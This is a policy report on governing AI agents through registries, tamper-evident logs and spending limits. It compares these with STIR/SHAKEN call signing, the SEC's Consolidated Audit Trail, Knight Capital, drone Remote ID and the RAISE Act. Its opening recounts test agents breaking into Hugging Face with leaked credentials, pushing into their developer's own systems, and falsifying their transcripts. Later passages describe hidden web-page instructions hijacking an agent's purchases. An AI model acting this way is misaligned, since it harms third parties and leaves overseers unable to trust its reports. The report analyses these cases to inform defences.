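**Hugging Face detected the activity before OpenAI did.** In its technical report, OpenAI dates the start of the activity to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face caught the intrusion that week. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, 11 days after the start and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had already found agents using a similar message board in an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was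 no need to stop the run.

**Tracing the attack to its source** took some luck. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. These three matches convinced the companies that they were probably investigating the same incident.

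Hugging Face could describe the attack in great detail without knowing who was behind it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The company reconstructed these actions from logs the agents left on a machine they had taken over, and matched them with its own records.

### What a registry would have changed

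A registry would almost certainly not have prevented the attack. The model that carried out most of it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Warner's bill and China's filing duty cover only services that companies offer to users, so neither would have required OpenAI to register it.

Even if Hugging Face had refused all unregistered agents, the attackers' requests would have appeared to come from its own customers, many of whom legitimately use software to upload and download files. The attackers used credentials that customers had accidentally exposed online. One agent found 14 of these credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them with the others.

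The attackers could not have used leaked credentials if Hugging Face had tied each one to a key on the customer's device, as Drake's tokens do for agents. But they also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, which better credentials don't fix. A site can also tie credentials to devices without a registry.

Slowing unregistered visitors doesn't work well against so many agents either. If a site allows each visitor ten requests a minute, a single agent needs about three and a half days to send 50,000 requests, but seven hundred agents need only about seven minutes. To slow them down, the site would have to recognise that they belong together, but these agents were operating through other people's accounts and machines.

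A registry might have helped more with tracing. If AI developers had been required to list a security contact and the names of the servers they use for dangerous tests, Hugging Face could have looked up the server name it found in its investigation. It is unclear when its staff found that name, but a lookup after the disclosure on 16 July could have saved at most four days. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but an earlier warning would still have been useful because other agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

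Such a list is much simpler than a registry of agents. It would have one entry for OpenAI instead of tens of thousands for the running copies of its agents, and it wouldn't require a rogue agent to present an identifier. But the developer would have to list its servers honestly, and the list wouldn't help against a criminal who runs a downloaded model on rented machines.

Even with the source identified, the investigators would have depended on the agents' own accounts of what they did, which weren't fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read them. METR found falsified steps, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator therefore needs at least one log that the agent can't alter.

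Verified identity would probably have helped the defenders most. When Hugging Face's staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines. With a credential that identified them as a known security team, they might have got help from the first provider they asked. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. A credential would have been useful to the defenders even though the attackers, who didn't need anyone's permission, would not have applied for one.

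### Signed phone calls in the United States

American phone companies have been testing a similar approach since 2021. A fraudster can spoof a call, making it appear to come from any number, including that of Denise's bank. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, requires phone companies to use **STIR/SHAKEN**, a system in which the company that puts a call onto the network signs it.

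The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains the steps. When the bank calls Denise, the bank's phone company attaches a signed statement with the bank's number and a grade. A grade of A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. B means it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number, and C means it can vouch for neither. Denise's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

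An industry body sets the rules for who may sign, and 11 approved authorities issue the certificates. The system resembles the one for website certificates, except that a regulator requires phone companies to take part.

The FCC also keeps a registry of phone companies, the **Robocall Mitigation Database**, to reduce automated calls. Every company that carries calls must file its business details and its plan for preventing illegal calls, and the database has more than 11,000 filings. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Under Warner's draft, by contrast, refusing unregistered agents would be optional.

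Removal therefore effectively disconnects a company from the American phone network, as the law firm Wiley observed in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025). In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should not be removed. It removed 185 companies on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 on 25 August, and said they could return only with the express approval of two of its bureaus. On 2 September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed another 14 for breaking its robocall rules and gave the rest of the industry two days to block their calls.

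Deciding to remove a company can take much longer than two days. Eight months passed between the December 2024 order and the mass removals. Most of those removals were for deficient paperwork, so the number of companies removed doesn't show how many had carried illegal calls. Some may have been small or defunct companies that never answered the FCC's letters.

### What happened to illegal calls

Nobody publishes a reliable long-run count of illegal calls, and the available figures show different trends. The Federal Trade Commission received more than 3.4 million complaints about robocalls in the 2021 financial year and about 1.1 million in 2024. Complaints can fall because phone companies block or label more calls, or because people give up complaining. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and almost 53 billion in 2024,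 although its totals include legal calls such as pharmacy reminders.

Recent figures show no clear trend either. TransNexus, which sells robocall prevention software, counts the signed robocalls that reach its customers. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) reports an increase in robocalls signed with a B grade, its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) reports a fall at every grade, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports little change. Robocalls also arrive with valid signatures, including A grades, because a scammer who rents a genuine number has the right to use it and the signature doesn't reveal what he plans to say.

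Adoption is also uneven. TNS (2026), a company that sells call-screening services, reported that phone companies signed 85 per cent of traffic between the largest carriers in 2025, but only 17.5 per cent of traffic between smaller ones. Many smaller carriers still use older equipment that can't carry the signatures, and TNS says that robocallers hide among them. A small carrier that refused every unsigned call from its peers would lose more than four-fifths of that traffic. The same problem appears in the row of the table where few honest agents register, and it helps explain why the FCC makes phone companies refuse calls from unlisted companies rather than all unsigned calls.

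The database's own weak point is admission. A robocaller who loses one company can set up another and file again under a new name, which moves the database towards the row in which harmful actors register freely. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) voted on proposals to keep bad actors out, and its longer notice also discusses how to stop those it has removed from coming back. Better checks on applicants would help, but with 11,000 filings they would also take the FCC a great deal of work.

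Targeted refusal has had the clearest success. In July 2022 the FCC acted against eight phone companies linked to a huge car-warranty scam, and told the rest of the industry to stop carrying the scam's calls. By December it reported that such calls had fallen by 99 per cent since June. This is good evidence that cutting off a known source works when everybody has to do it. But investigators found the source by tracing calls back from one company to the next, not by using the registry. They could do this because each phone company knows which company handed it a call.

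An agent registry would be easier to evade than the phone database. Every call to an American number has to enter through a phone company, so a company removed from the database can't reach the network directly. But an agent that a website refuses can return with a stolen password and pass as a person. Refusal would therefore work best where people's logins are hard for others to use. Estonia's tax board, which uses ID cards and passcodes, is better placed to turn away an unregistered agent than a shop that asks only for an email address and a password.

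## How much should be recorded, and who may read it?

By default, agents leave no trail like the one American investigators used to trace the car-warranty calls. Some people want a common record of what agents do, because it is hard to establish who caused a loss without one. Others fear that once people use agents for most of their errands, a central record of every agent's actions will reveal what everyone does. The evidence so far favours short entries that investigators can link across companies, with names and details held elsewhere and released case by case.

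### The case for a common record, and against it

CEPS argues that rules about what agents may do are unreliable without infrastructure that lets people attribute actions and contest decisions. It also warns that fabricated evidence could become indistinguishable from real evidence.

Suppose Denise's agent pays $900 for a dishwasher. She produces a screenshot showing a $600 limit, and the start-up produces a transcript in which she raises it to $1,000. Anyone could fake either document in seconds. Without a record that neither of them could have altered, a court would have to guess which limit applied.

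This is a good argument for having a record, but CEPS doesn't specify who would keep it or who could read it, which is what worries opponents of a central record. The shop already knows that Denise bought a dishwasher, and her pharmacy knows what she bought there, but a central record would link these purchases. If her agent bought a pregnancy test, cancelled a wine subscription and asked about larger flats, all in one month, a curious official could guess that she was pregnant before she told her family.

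The record would also cover everybody to settle a few disputes. If one action in 10,000 leads to a dispute, the keeper stores 9,999 unneeded entries for each one used in a dispute, and a thief can steal them all.

### One purchase, recorded twice

Much depends on what an entry contains. The table shows two ways to record the purchase if Denise's agent keeps to her limit.

| | Short entry | Detailed entry |
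|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:32:07 | The time of each of 64 steps |
| Agent | Identifier K5-2208 | Identifier, provider, model version and standing instructions |
| Principal | Not given; the registry holds the name | Denise's name and address |
| Authority | Delegation 5518: one purchase, up to $600 | Her whole request, which explains that she needs a quiet machine because her father has dementia and is moving in |
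| Action | Bought one dishwasher for $579 | Compared nine models, with every web page and email the agent read |
| Outcome | Order accepted | Order number, delivery date and any commission |
| Link | Hash of the detailed entry | None needed |

The short entry shows that the agent stayed within its limit, and the registry can supply the provider's name. But the short entry can't show whether the agent chose the machine because of the commission, or whether a hidden instruction on a web page steered it. The detailed entry might show both, but it also contains a medical fact about Denise's father, who never agreed to have it recorded.

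The last row lets the shop hold the short entry while the provider holds the detailed one, so the shop never needs to read about Denise's father. If the provider later has to produce the detailed entry, an investigator can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the shop's entry. The two won't match if anyone has altered the text.

### Who keeps the entries

The provider sees the most of what an agent does, but it may be the party at fault and so have a reason to delete or edit its log. The shop has no reason to protect the provider, but it sees only its own sale. An escrow agent could hold the name behind an identifier, as in the voluntary scheme described earlier, or whole log entries. A state database would make it easiest to follow an agent from one company to the next, but it would also give thieves and officials the most data to misuse.

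When the shop and the provider keep separate entries, each set can also reveal gaps in the other. If the shop has an order with no matching entry at the provider, someone either failed to log it or deleted the entry. A single database allows this comparison only if both sides report to it.

### How a log reveals later changes

A signature helps to show who wrote an entry, but it doesn't stop the signer from changing its own entry and signing it again.

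A **hash chain** addresses this. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the start-up edits entry 400 of its 1,000-entry log so that Denise's limit reads $1,000. The hash of entry 400 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 401. The start-up can correct entry 401, but that changes its hash, so the start-up must also correct entry 402, and so on through all 600 later entries.

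A computer can do this in under a second, so a chain the start-up keeps to itself proves very little. The start-up has to send its latest hash to an outsider regularly, perhaps hourly. If the start-up later rewrites the log, the new chain won't match the outsider's copy. The outsider holds only a string of characters, so it learns nothing about Denise.

The start-up can delete text without breaking the chain if the log chains only the hashes and stores the text separately. When Denise's text is no longer needed, the start-up deletes it and keeps its hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. The start-up needs to add a long random number to each text before hashing it. Otherwise somebody could work out the contents by hashing every likely price until one matched.

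None of this reveals an entry that was false when the agent wrote it, as some were in the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, so software separate from the agent should write the log.

### Who may read it, and for how long

Denise should be able to read everything about her own agent, and the shop needs its own sales records. The harder choice is whether officials may only look up individual cases or may also search the whole record for patterns. A case search starts with a complaint and involves reading a few entries. A pattern search might find 500 agents that paid the same fake invoice, including some whose owners hadn't noticed, but officials would have to read the entries of people nobody suspects.

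One compromise is to let officials search short entries that omit names, but require a court order before anyone learns who is behind a suspicious one. Officials should also leave a record of each search. Estonia's data tracker, which lets people see who has looked at their files, would be a good model.

The right storage period depends on how long a dispute can take to appear. Card networks generally allow about 120 days to dispute a purchase. HMRC normally has 12 months after receiving a tax return to open an enquiry, and can go back as far as 20 years if the taxpayer deliberately misled it. Keeping a full record of every dishwasher purchase for 20 years would be excessive. A sensible rule would require detailed entries to be deleted fairly soon and short entries to be kept for as long as the relevant claims can arise.

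Denise's wishes can't always decide the matter. Warner's draft would give users the right to have an agent's records deleted. That would protect Denise's privacy, but it would also let a fraudster erase the evidence against him, except for the shop's short entry.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including ranking job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The list would probably cover an employer's hiring agent, but not Denise's shopping agent or Ruth's tax agent.

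Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace its operation and notice risks. The Act specifies little about what an entry must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

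The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short enough that the investigator who looked into Ruth's travel expenses a year after they were filed could have found no logs, even if the rule had covered her agent. Regulators can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons. A job applicant whom the system rejects may have a right to an explanation. The Act doesn't give her the logs, but data protection law may entitle her to the personal data in them.

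The Act also creates a database of high-risk systems, most of which the public can read. It lists products rather than individual actions. According to SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), which reproduces the original text, a provider must register itself and its system before selling the system. This applies even if the provider has concluded that a system used for a listed purpose isn't high-risk. Some entries, including those for policing and border control, go into a restricted section. According to *Article 49, EU AI Act*, only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access that section.

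A job applicant could therefore look up who provides a hiring system, but not what it did with her application. The same division makes sense for agents, because the public has good reason to know which products exist and who is responsible for them, but very little reason to see what agents do for other people.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

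Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists the duty to register in the database as formally applicable since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the other duties begin. It is unclear how many providers will register before then. The Act can't yet provide evidence on whether such logs help anyone, so the best evidence comes from older records in other fields.

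### A record of every stock order

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation because the trading was spread across many markets that kept separate records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, had already proposed a single record on 26 May. That record became the Consolidated Audit Trail, which is the closest thing yet to a central log of what software does on people's behalf.

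The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how regulators got trading records before the consolidated audit trail. For decades brokers answered regulators' questions on forms known as blue sheets, after the colour of the paper. An electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s, but it covers only completed trades, so it can't reveal spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders he intends to cancel.

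The same gap would matter for agents. If a hijacked agent tries to pay 40 strangers and succeeds once, a log of completed payments shows only one odd purchase. Recording the 39 refused payments as well would make the attack visible.

The audit trail records each order from its origin through every change, transfer, cancellation and sale. Each company that handles the order gives it an identifier, and the central system links the identifiers into one chain. The system tracks a customer across several brokers using a number made from a scrambled version of her tax number. An agent log could link a purchase from Denise's agent to the shop and the bank in much the same way.

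The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report that the system was fully operational until July 2024. In 2024 the system received 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the 58 billion daily records estimated in the plan.

The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that one of the later savings came from permission to delete data more than three years old.

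Despite these overruns, the cost per entry is tiny. At 2024 volumes, the 2026 budget comes to about $1 per million events. If 100 million people each had agents that took 1,000 loggable actions a day, a central record at that price would cost about $37 million a year. This estimate leaves out what brokers spend on reporting and assumes entries as short and regular as stock orders. Even so, cost is a weak objection to a log of short entries, though complete transcripts would cost far more.

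Consistency may be harder to achieve. Brokers send their data in several formats, even though stock orders are among the most uniform actions in the economy, and the SEC says converting them uses computing power and causes problems later on. Agents also book lorries, edit medical records and write to landlords, so agreeing on a common format for recording their actions would take much more work.

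Accurate clocks matter too. If Denise withdraws her agent's authority one second before it pays, but the bank's clock is two seconds slow, the log will show the payment first. The SEC's latest proposal would require most trading firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

### How the audit trail lost its names

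The original plan had the system collect customers' names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers. In 2020 the SEC excused the exchanges from collecting tax numbers, full birth dates and account numbers for individuals. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made the changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete what they already held.

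Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, calling the audit trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information." His association represents financial firms that have to help pay for the system, so privacy may not be its only motive. But the fear of leaks is reasonable. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*, reported that in July 2026 the association pointed to an official investigation into leaked SEC case files. The leak did not involve the audit trail, but it is some evidence of how well the SEC protects its data.

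Regulators can still find out who placed an order by asking the broker, which normally has ten business days to reply. Investigators can follow one unnamed customer across every market, then request a name when they have a reason. This arrangement is the most useful part of the history for designing an agent log. Ten days would be too slow to stop a theft in progress, but freezing an agent's credential doesn't require knowing its owner's name.

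However, removing names does not make the record anonymous. The customer number is the same at every broker, so anyone with access who knows about one of a person's trades may be able to find the rest. Likewise, a neighbour who knew when Denise bought her dishwasher and what it cost could pick out her agent's number and read a year of her shopping. Pairwise identifiers, which differ from one shop to the next, would prevent this but make the agent harder to trace, and no design fully avoids this trade-off.

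Rules on access therefore still matter. Regulators may use the audit trail only to regulate and monitor the market. The SEC has asked for ideas on how to stop an insider from using it to target someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus." Private litigants can't use it at all. If the same rule applied to an agent log, a regulator could trace the agent that harmed the repair shop in the earlier example, but the shop couldn't use the log to sue for its $2,000.

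A class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the system, and in February 2026 the court extended a pause in the case until mid-July. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in July 2025 threw out the plan for splitting the costs between exchanges and brokers. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026, and opponents challenged it within days.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and to pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1 reports that comments are open until 25 January 2027. Brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. After years of lawsuits and cuts, the SEC evidently still thinks a central record of orders without the names is worth having.

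The audit trail also has a gap, because it covers shares and options but not stock-index futures, which a different regulator oversees. Regulators traced the 2010 crash that prompted the trail largely to a huge sale of these futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. A record of agents' payments might similarly miss the email or the altered medical file that led to a harmful payment.

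### A number plate that few police could read

The American rules for drones put much less in a central record. Owners must register most drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Under the Remote ID system, the drone also uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifier, its position and the position of its controls. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive this information, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and those it authorises can connect the identifier to the owner's name.

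The rule creates no central history of flights. The FAA first proposed that drones also report their positions over the internet, then dropped the idea after objections about cost, coverage and privacy. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the broadcast requirement was an unlawful search. It held that pilots generally can't expect the location of a drone in open airspace to be private, but did not rule out later challenges if officials misuse the data.

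Compliance is hard to measure. Dronelife (2024) reported that the FAA delayed enforcement from September 2023 to 16 March 2024 to give drone manufacturers and operators more time, which suggests that many weren't ready. A receiver can detect only the drones that broadcast, so counting the others requires radar or cameras. Similarly, an agent log can't show how many agents never write to it.

The evidence is better on whether police can use the data, and for years most could not. *Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how it could help an investigation. The FAA was building a way for police to look up drone owners but had no timetable for releasing it. GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* adds that local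 police may lack the equipment to read the signal.

Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had a working lookup system that parts of the Department of Homeland Security could use. The Justice Department chose not to take part. In March the FAA showed police at a national conference how to use an app that displays registration data. Homeland Security had planned to finish its own app by August 2025. GAO asked about that app in January 2026 and was still waiting for an answer months later.

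The drone rules show that a government can require an identifier and restrict access to names without storing everyone's movements. They also show that the identifier can take years to become much use to the people who need it. The comparison has limits, because a police officer can see a drone and know there is something to look up, while a shop whose website has crashed may not know that an agent was responsible.

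A system for identifying agents should also work for small relying parties. A bank can employ people to interpret agents' identifiers and pursue the companies behind them. Denise's local repair shop is more like the county sheriff who has never heard of Remote ID. It would need ordinary website software that records the identifier automatically, and a simple way to send a complaint to whoever is responsible for the agent.

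## Which powers make limits on use hold?

A usage limit works only if someone who can refuse the action checks the limit before the agent acts. Banks and card networks can do that in seconds. Regulators usually need weeks or months, and those with new powers over AI supervise the companies that develop models, not individual agents. Regulators can probably help most by requiring the faster parties to check limits, as American rules already require of stockbrokers.

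Suppose Marta, a conference organiser in Lisbon, tells her agent to buy supplies for an event for no more than €500. A hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent try to spend €900 at a fake shop. Somebody might stop the purchase at any of five points.

| Where the limit applies | Who acts | How fast | How an agent or its owner gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential or delegation | Marta sets the limit and the recipient's software reads it | At once, but a later change takes effect only when the recipient next checks | Uses Marta's password or saved card instead |
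| Relying party | The shop or public office | Usually under a second | Goes elsewhere, or passes as a human customer |
| Payment or hosting company | The bank, card network or cloud company | Seconds for a payment, hours or days for hosting | Pays in cryptocurrency, or moves to another host |
| Provider | The company that runs the agent | Seconds if software is watching, days if people have to notice | Runs on a downloaded model, with no outside provider |
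| Regulator's order | A public authority, sometimes through a court | Weeks to years | The company pays the fine and carries on, or nobody can find the operator |

The fake shop wants the money, so it will ignore the €500 limit in the credential. Even honest shops would have trouble enforcing the limit, since each one sees only its own sale. If the agent spent €400 at each of five honest shops, every purchase would be within the limit, but the total would be €2,000. Marta's bank sees every payment, so it could refuse the second.

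A spending limit therefore works best at the bank or card network. But a bank has little information beyond payments, so it can't stop the agent from signing a contract to hire a hall for €20,000, payable in March, or from deleting the list of attendees. The hall's owner could check whether the agent has authority to sign, and the provider could build the agent without the ability to delete files.

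The provider sees more than anyone else and can stop every copy of an agent at once, but it has to notice the problem first. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to detect what its own agents were doing. A provider that charges by the task also earns less when its agents stop early.

A cloud company can stop an agent completely by switching off the machines it runs on. But the company usually can't see what its customers' software is doing, so it has to wait for a complaint. If Marta's provider runs 10,000 customers' agents from one account, suspending that account stops them all.

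Regulators are the slowest, but they can compel everyone else to act, as the FCC did when it ordered the phone industry to stop carrying car-warranty robocalls.

### One cap and ten sub-agents

Suppose Marta's agent divides the job among ten sub-agents, one for badges, one for coffee and so on. The agent itself buys nothing. The amount at risk depends on how the sub-agents receive her €500 cap.

| Treatment of the cap | Most the ten can spend | Drawback |
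|---|---|---|
| Each sub-agent inherits the full €500 | €5,000 | Marta can lose ten times what she allowed |
| The agent divides the cap, €50 each | €500 | A €120 order for badges fails even if the other nine have spent nothing |
| All ten draw on one shared ledger | €500 | Every purchase has to wait for the ledger, and all of them stop if it fails |

Inheritance is an easy mistake to make, because a programmer only has to copy the parent's permissions to each sub-agent. The total also grows quickly. If each of the ten starts ten more, those hundred sub-agents can spend €50,000. Singapore's guidance recommends that an agent never have wider permissions than the person it acts for, but each of these sub-agents individually meets that recommendation.

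The shared ledger is the most useful arrangement, but it has to reserve money before it approves a purchase. Suppose two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, see €100 left, and spend €80 each. Together they exceed the limit by €60. If the ledger reserves €80 for the first request before it processes the second, only €20 is left and the second request fails. Hotels do much the same when they put a hold on a guest's card.

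Someone other than the agents must keep the ledger, or a hijacked agent could rewrite it. A bank can do this easily if all ten sub-agents pay with the same token. If the agent can use a second card saved in Marta's browser, the bank's ledger won't include that spending. The cap also needs an end date, because a limit of €500 a day allows €15,000 in a month.

Counting is harder when the limit isn't about money, because no bank keeps a total. Ten sub-agents that may each send 200 emails a day can send 2,000 between them. Marta's provider would have to keep the total, or her email company could.

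### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

American stockbrokers have had to apply limits of this kind since 2011. The SEC's **market access rule** covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls that catch mistaken and duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, according to a legal alert republished by Mondaq. The broker must apply these controls before an order reaches the market, and must manage them itself rather than leave them to a customer whose software sends the orders.

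On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, tried to fill 212 customer orders using a router, software that splits large orders into small ones and sends them to exchanges. The router had a known defect. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, it couldn't recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more, much like an AI agent that starts sub-agents without keeping a ledger of them.

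Knight Capital sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second, and traded more than 397 million shares (City A.M., *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*, 2013). The firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and nearly went bankrupt (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in the 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second, so a working limit might have stopped the router almost at once. Knight relied instead on its staff, who at one point made things worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly.

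The same thing could happen to Marta. An app can show a €500 limit on its settings page while the software that pays the shops never checks the setting, and she would find out only after the money was gone.

The SEC (2013) penalised Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight had already lost 38 times as much, so the penalty can have added little to its incentive to be careful. Penalties would matter more for providers of AI agents than for brokers. Knight lost its own money, but the €900 that Marta's agent wastes is hers, and her provider may lose nothing unless the law or a contract makes it pay.

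Knight had also reviewed its controls, as the rule required. But Compliance Week reported that the reviews mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and paid too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A certifier of agents could easily repeat this error. A better test would give an agent a €500 cap and a reason to start ten sub-agents, then check whether they could together spend more than €500.

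Someone must also set the limit at a sensible level. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle similar charges. It had set a limit of five million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

These cases don't show how well the rule works overall, because nobody publishes a count of the bad orders that brokers have blocked. Knight broke the rule, so its case is little evidence about firms that obey it. The design is still worth copying for payments. Every order has to go through a broker, as every card payment has to go through a bank, so a regulator can reach millions of transactions by supervising a fairly small number of companies. An agent's other activity on the web doesn't have to go through any such company.

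### China's limits on children's gaming

A government can also limit how much each person does, and use identity checks to enforce the limit across many companies. From November 2019, China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of video games on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 pm and 8 am. Players had to register under their real names so that games companies could tell children's accounts from adults'.

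The best-known test of the policy is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, by Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) in Nature Human Behaviour. The data came from Unity, an American company whose software runs many games, and covered 7.04 billion hours of play by 2.4 billion Chinese profiles, Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. The researchers compared play before and after the rule, between August 2019 and January 2020. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*.

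Zendle and colleagues found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen. Heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in a given week after the rule as before it. They had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as a meaningful increase, so they didn't conclude that the rule had backfired.

This is good evidence that the rule didn't greatly change gaming in China overall, but weaker evidence about children, because the profiles were anonymous and didn't show ages. If children made up a tenth of heavy players and the rule stopped half of them, heavy play would fall by only 5 per cent, and a seasonal rise among adults could easily hide that. There were also more profiles than people in China, so some people must have had several. A child who played three games for two hours each might therefore not have looked like a heavy player.

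In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour, between 8 pm and 9 pm, on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Zendle and colleagues ran a further check that included the 2021 changes and got much the same result. But Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier.

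Both results could be right. Tencent counted time on accounts registered to minors, so a boy who borrows his uncle's account counts as an adult. PC Gamer's *China's gaming restrictions are an 'ineffective policy' that hasn't cut playtime* mentions this trick. The limit may have held very well for children's accounts but much less well for children's total playing time. Nobody outside the companies can say how many children switched accounts and how many stopped playing.

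An agent could escape a cap tied to its code in the same way, by using Marta's own login. The evidence from China suggests that regulators should expect some evasion of this kind even when registration is compulsory and nearly universal.

One remedy is to check identity again during use. Tencent began scanning the faces of people who played on adults' accounts late at night. A bank could likewise ask Marta to approve any payment over €100 on her phone, whoever appears to be making it. Like the face scans, this would sometimes inconvenience honest adults.

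### New York's RAISE Act

Regulators have recently gained powers over the companies that develop the models agents run on. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the Act's duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

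*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of state law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years or whenever the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, and the developers share the cost of running the office.

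A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The statute sets this amount, although the office may write further rules. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The fine is large enough to punish a company that forgets to file, but one with a serious reason to stay off the list could afford it.

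The Attorney General can seek more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, by suing a large developer that fails to report an incident, makes false statements about its safety practices or breaks its own published safety framework. The Act gives victims no right to sue. Its penalty caps apply per violation, whereas Warner's bill would count every affected user separately.

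New York was still setting up its enforcement in late 2026. Spangler (2026) reported the new office's first full-time appointment in September (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office had opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will also work on scams, privacy and cybersecurity (*Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026).

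None of this would help Marta directly, because the Act is about catastrophes, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has happened, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, because it apparently injured nobody and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. It could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to falsify their transcripts, but this was during a test, and the Act excludes deception that a test is designed to bring out. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies.

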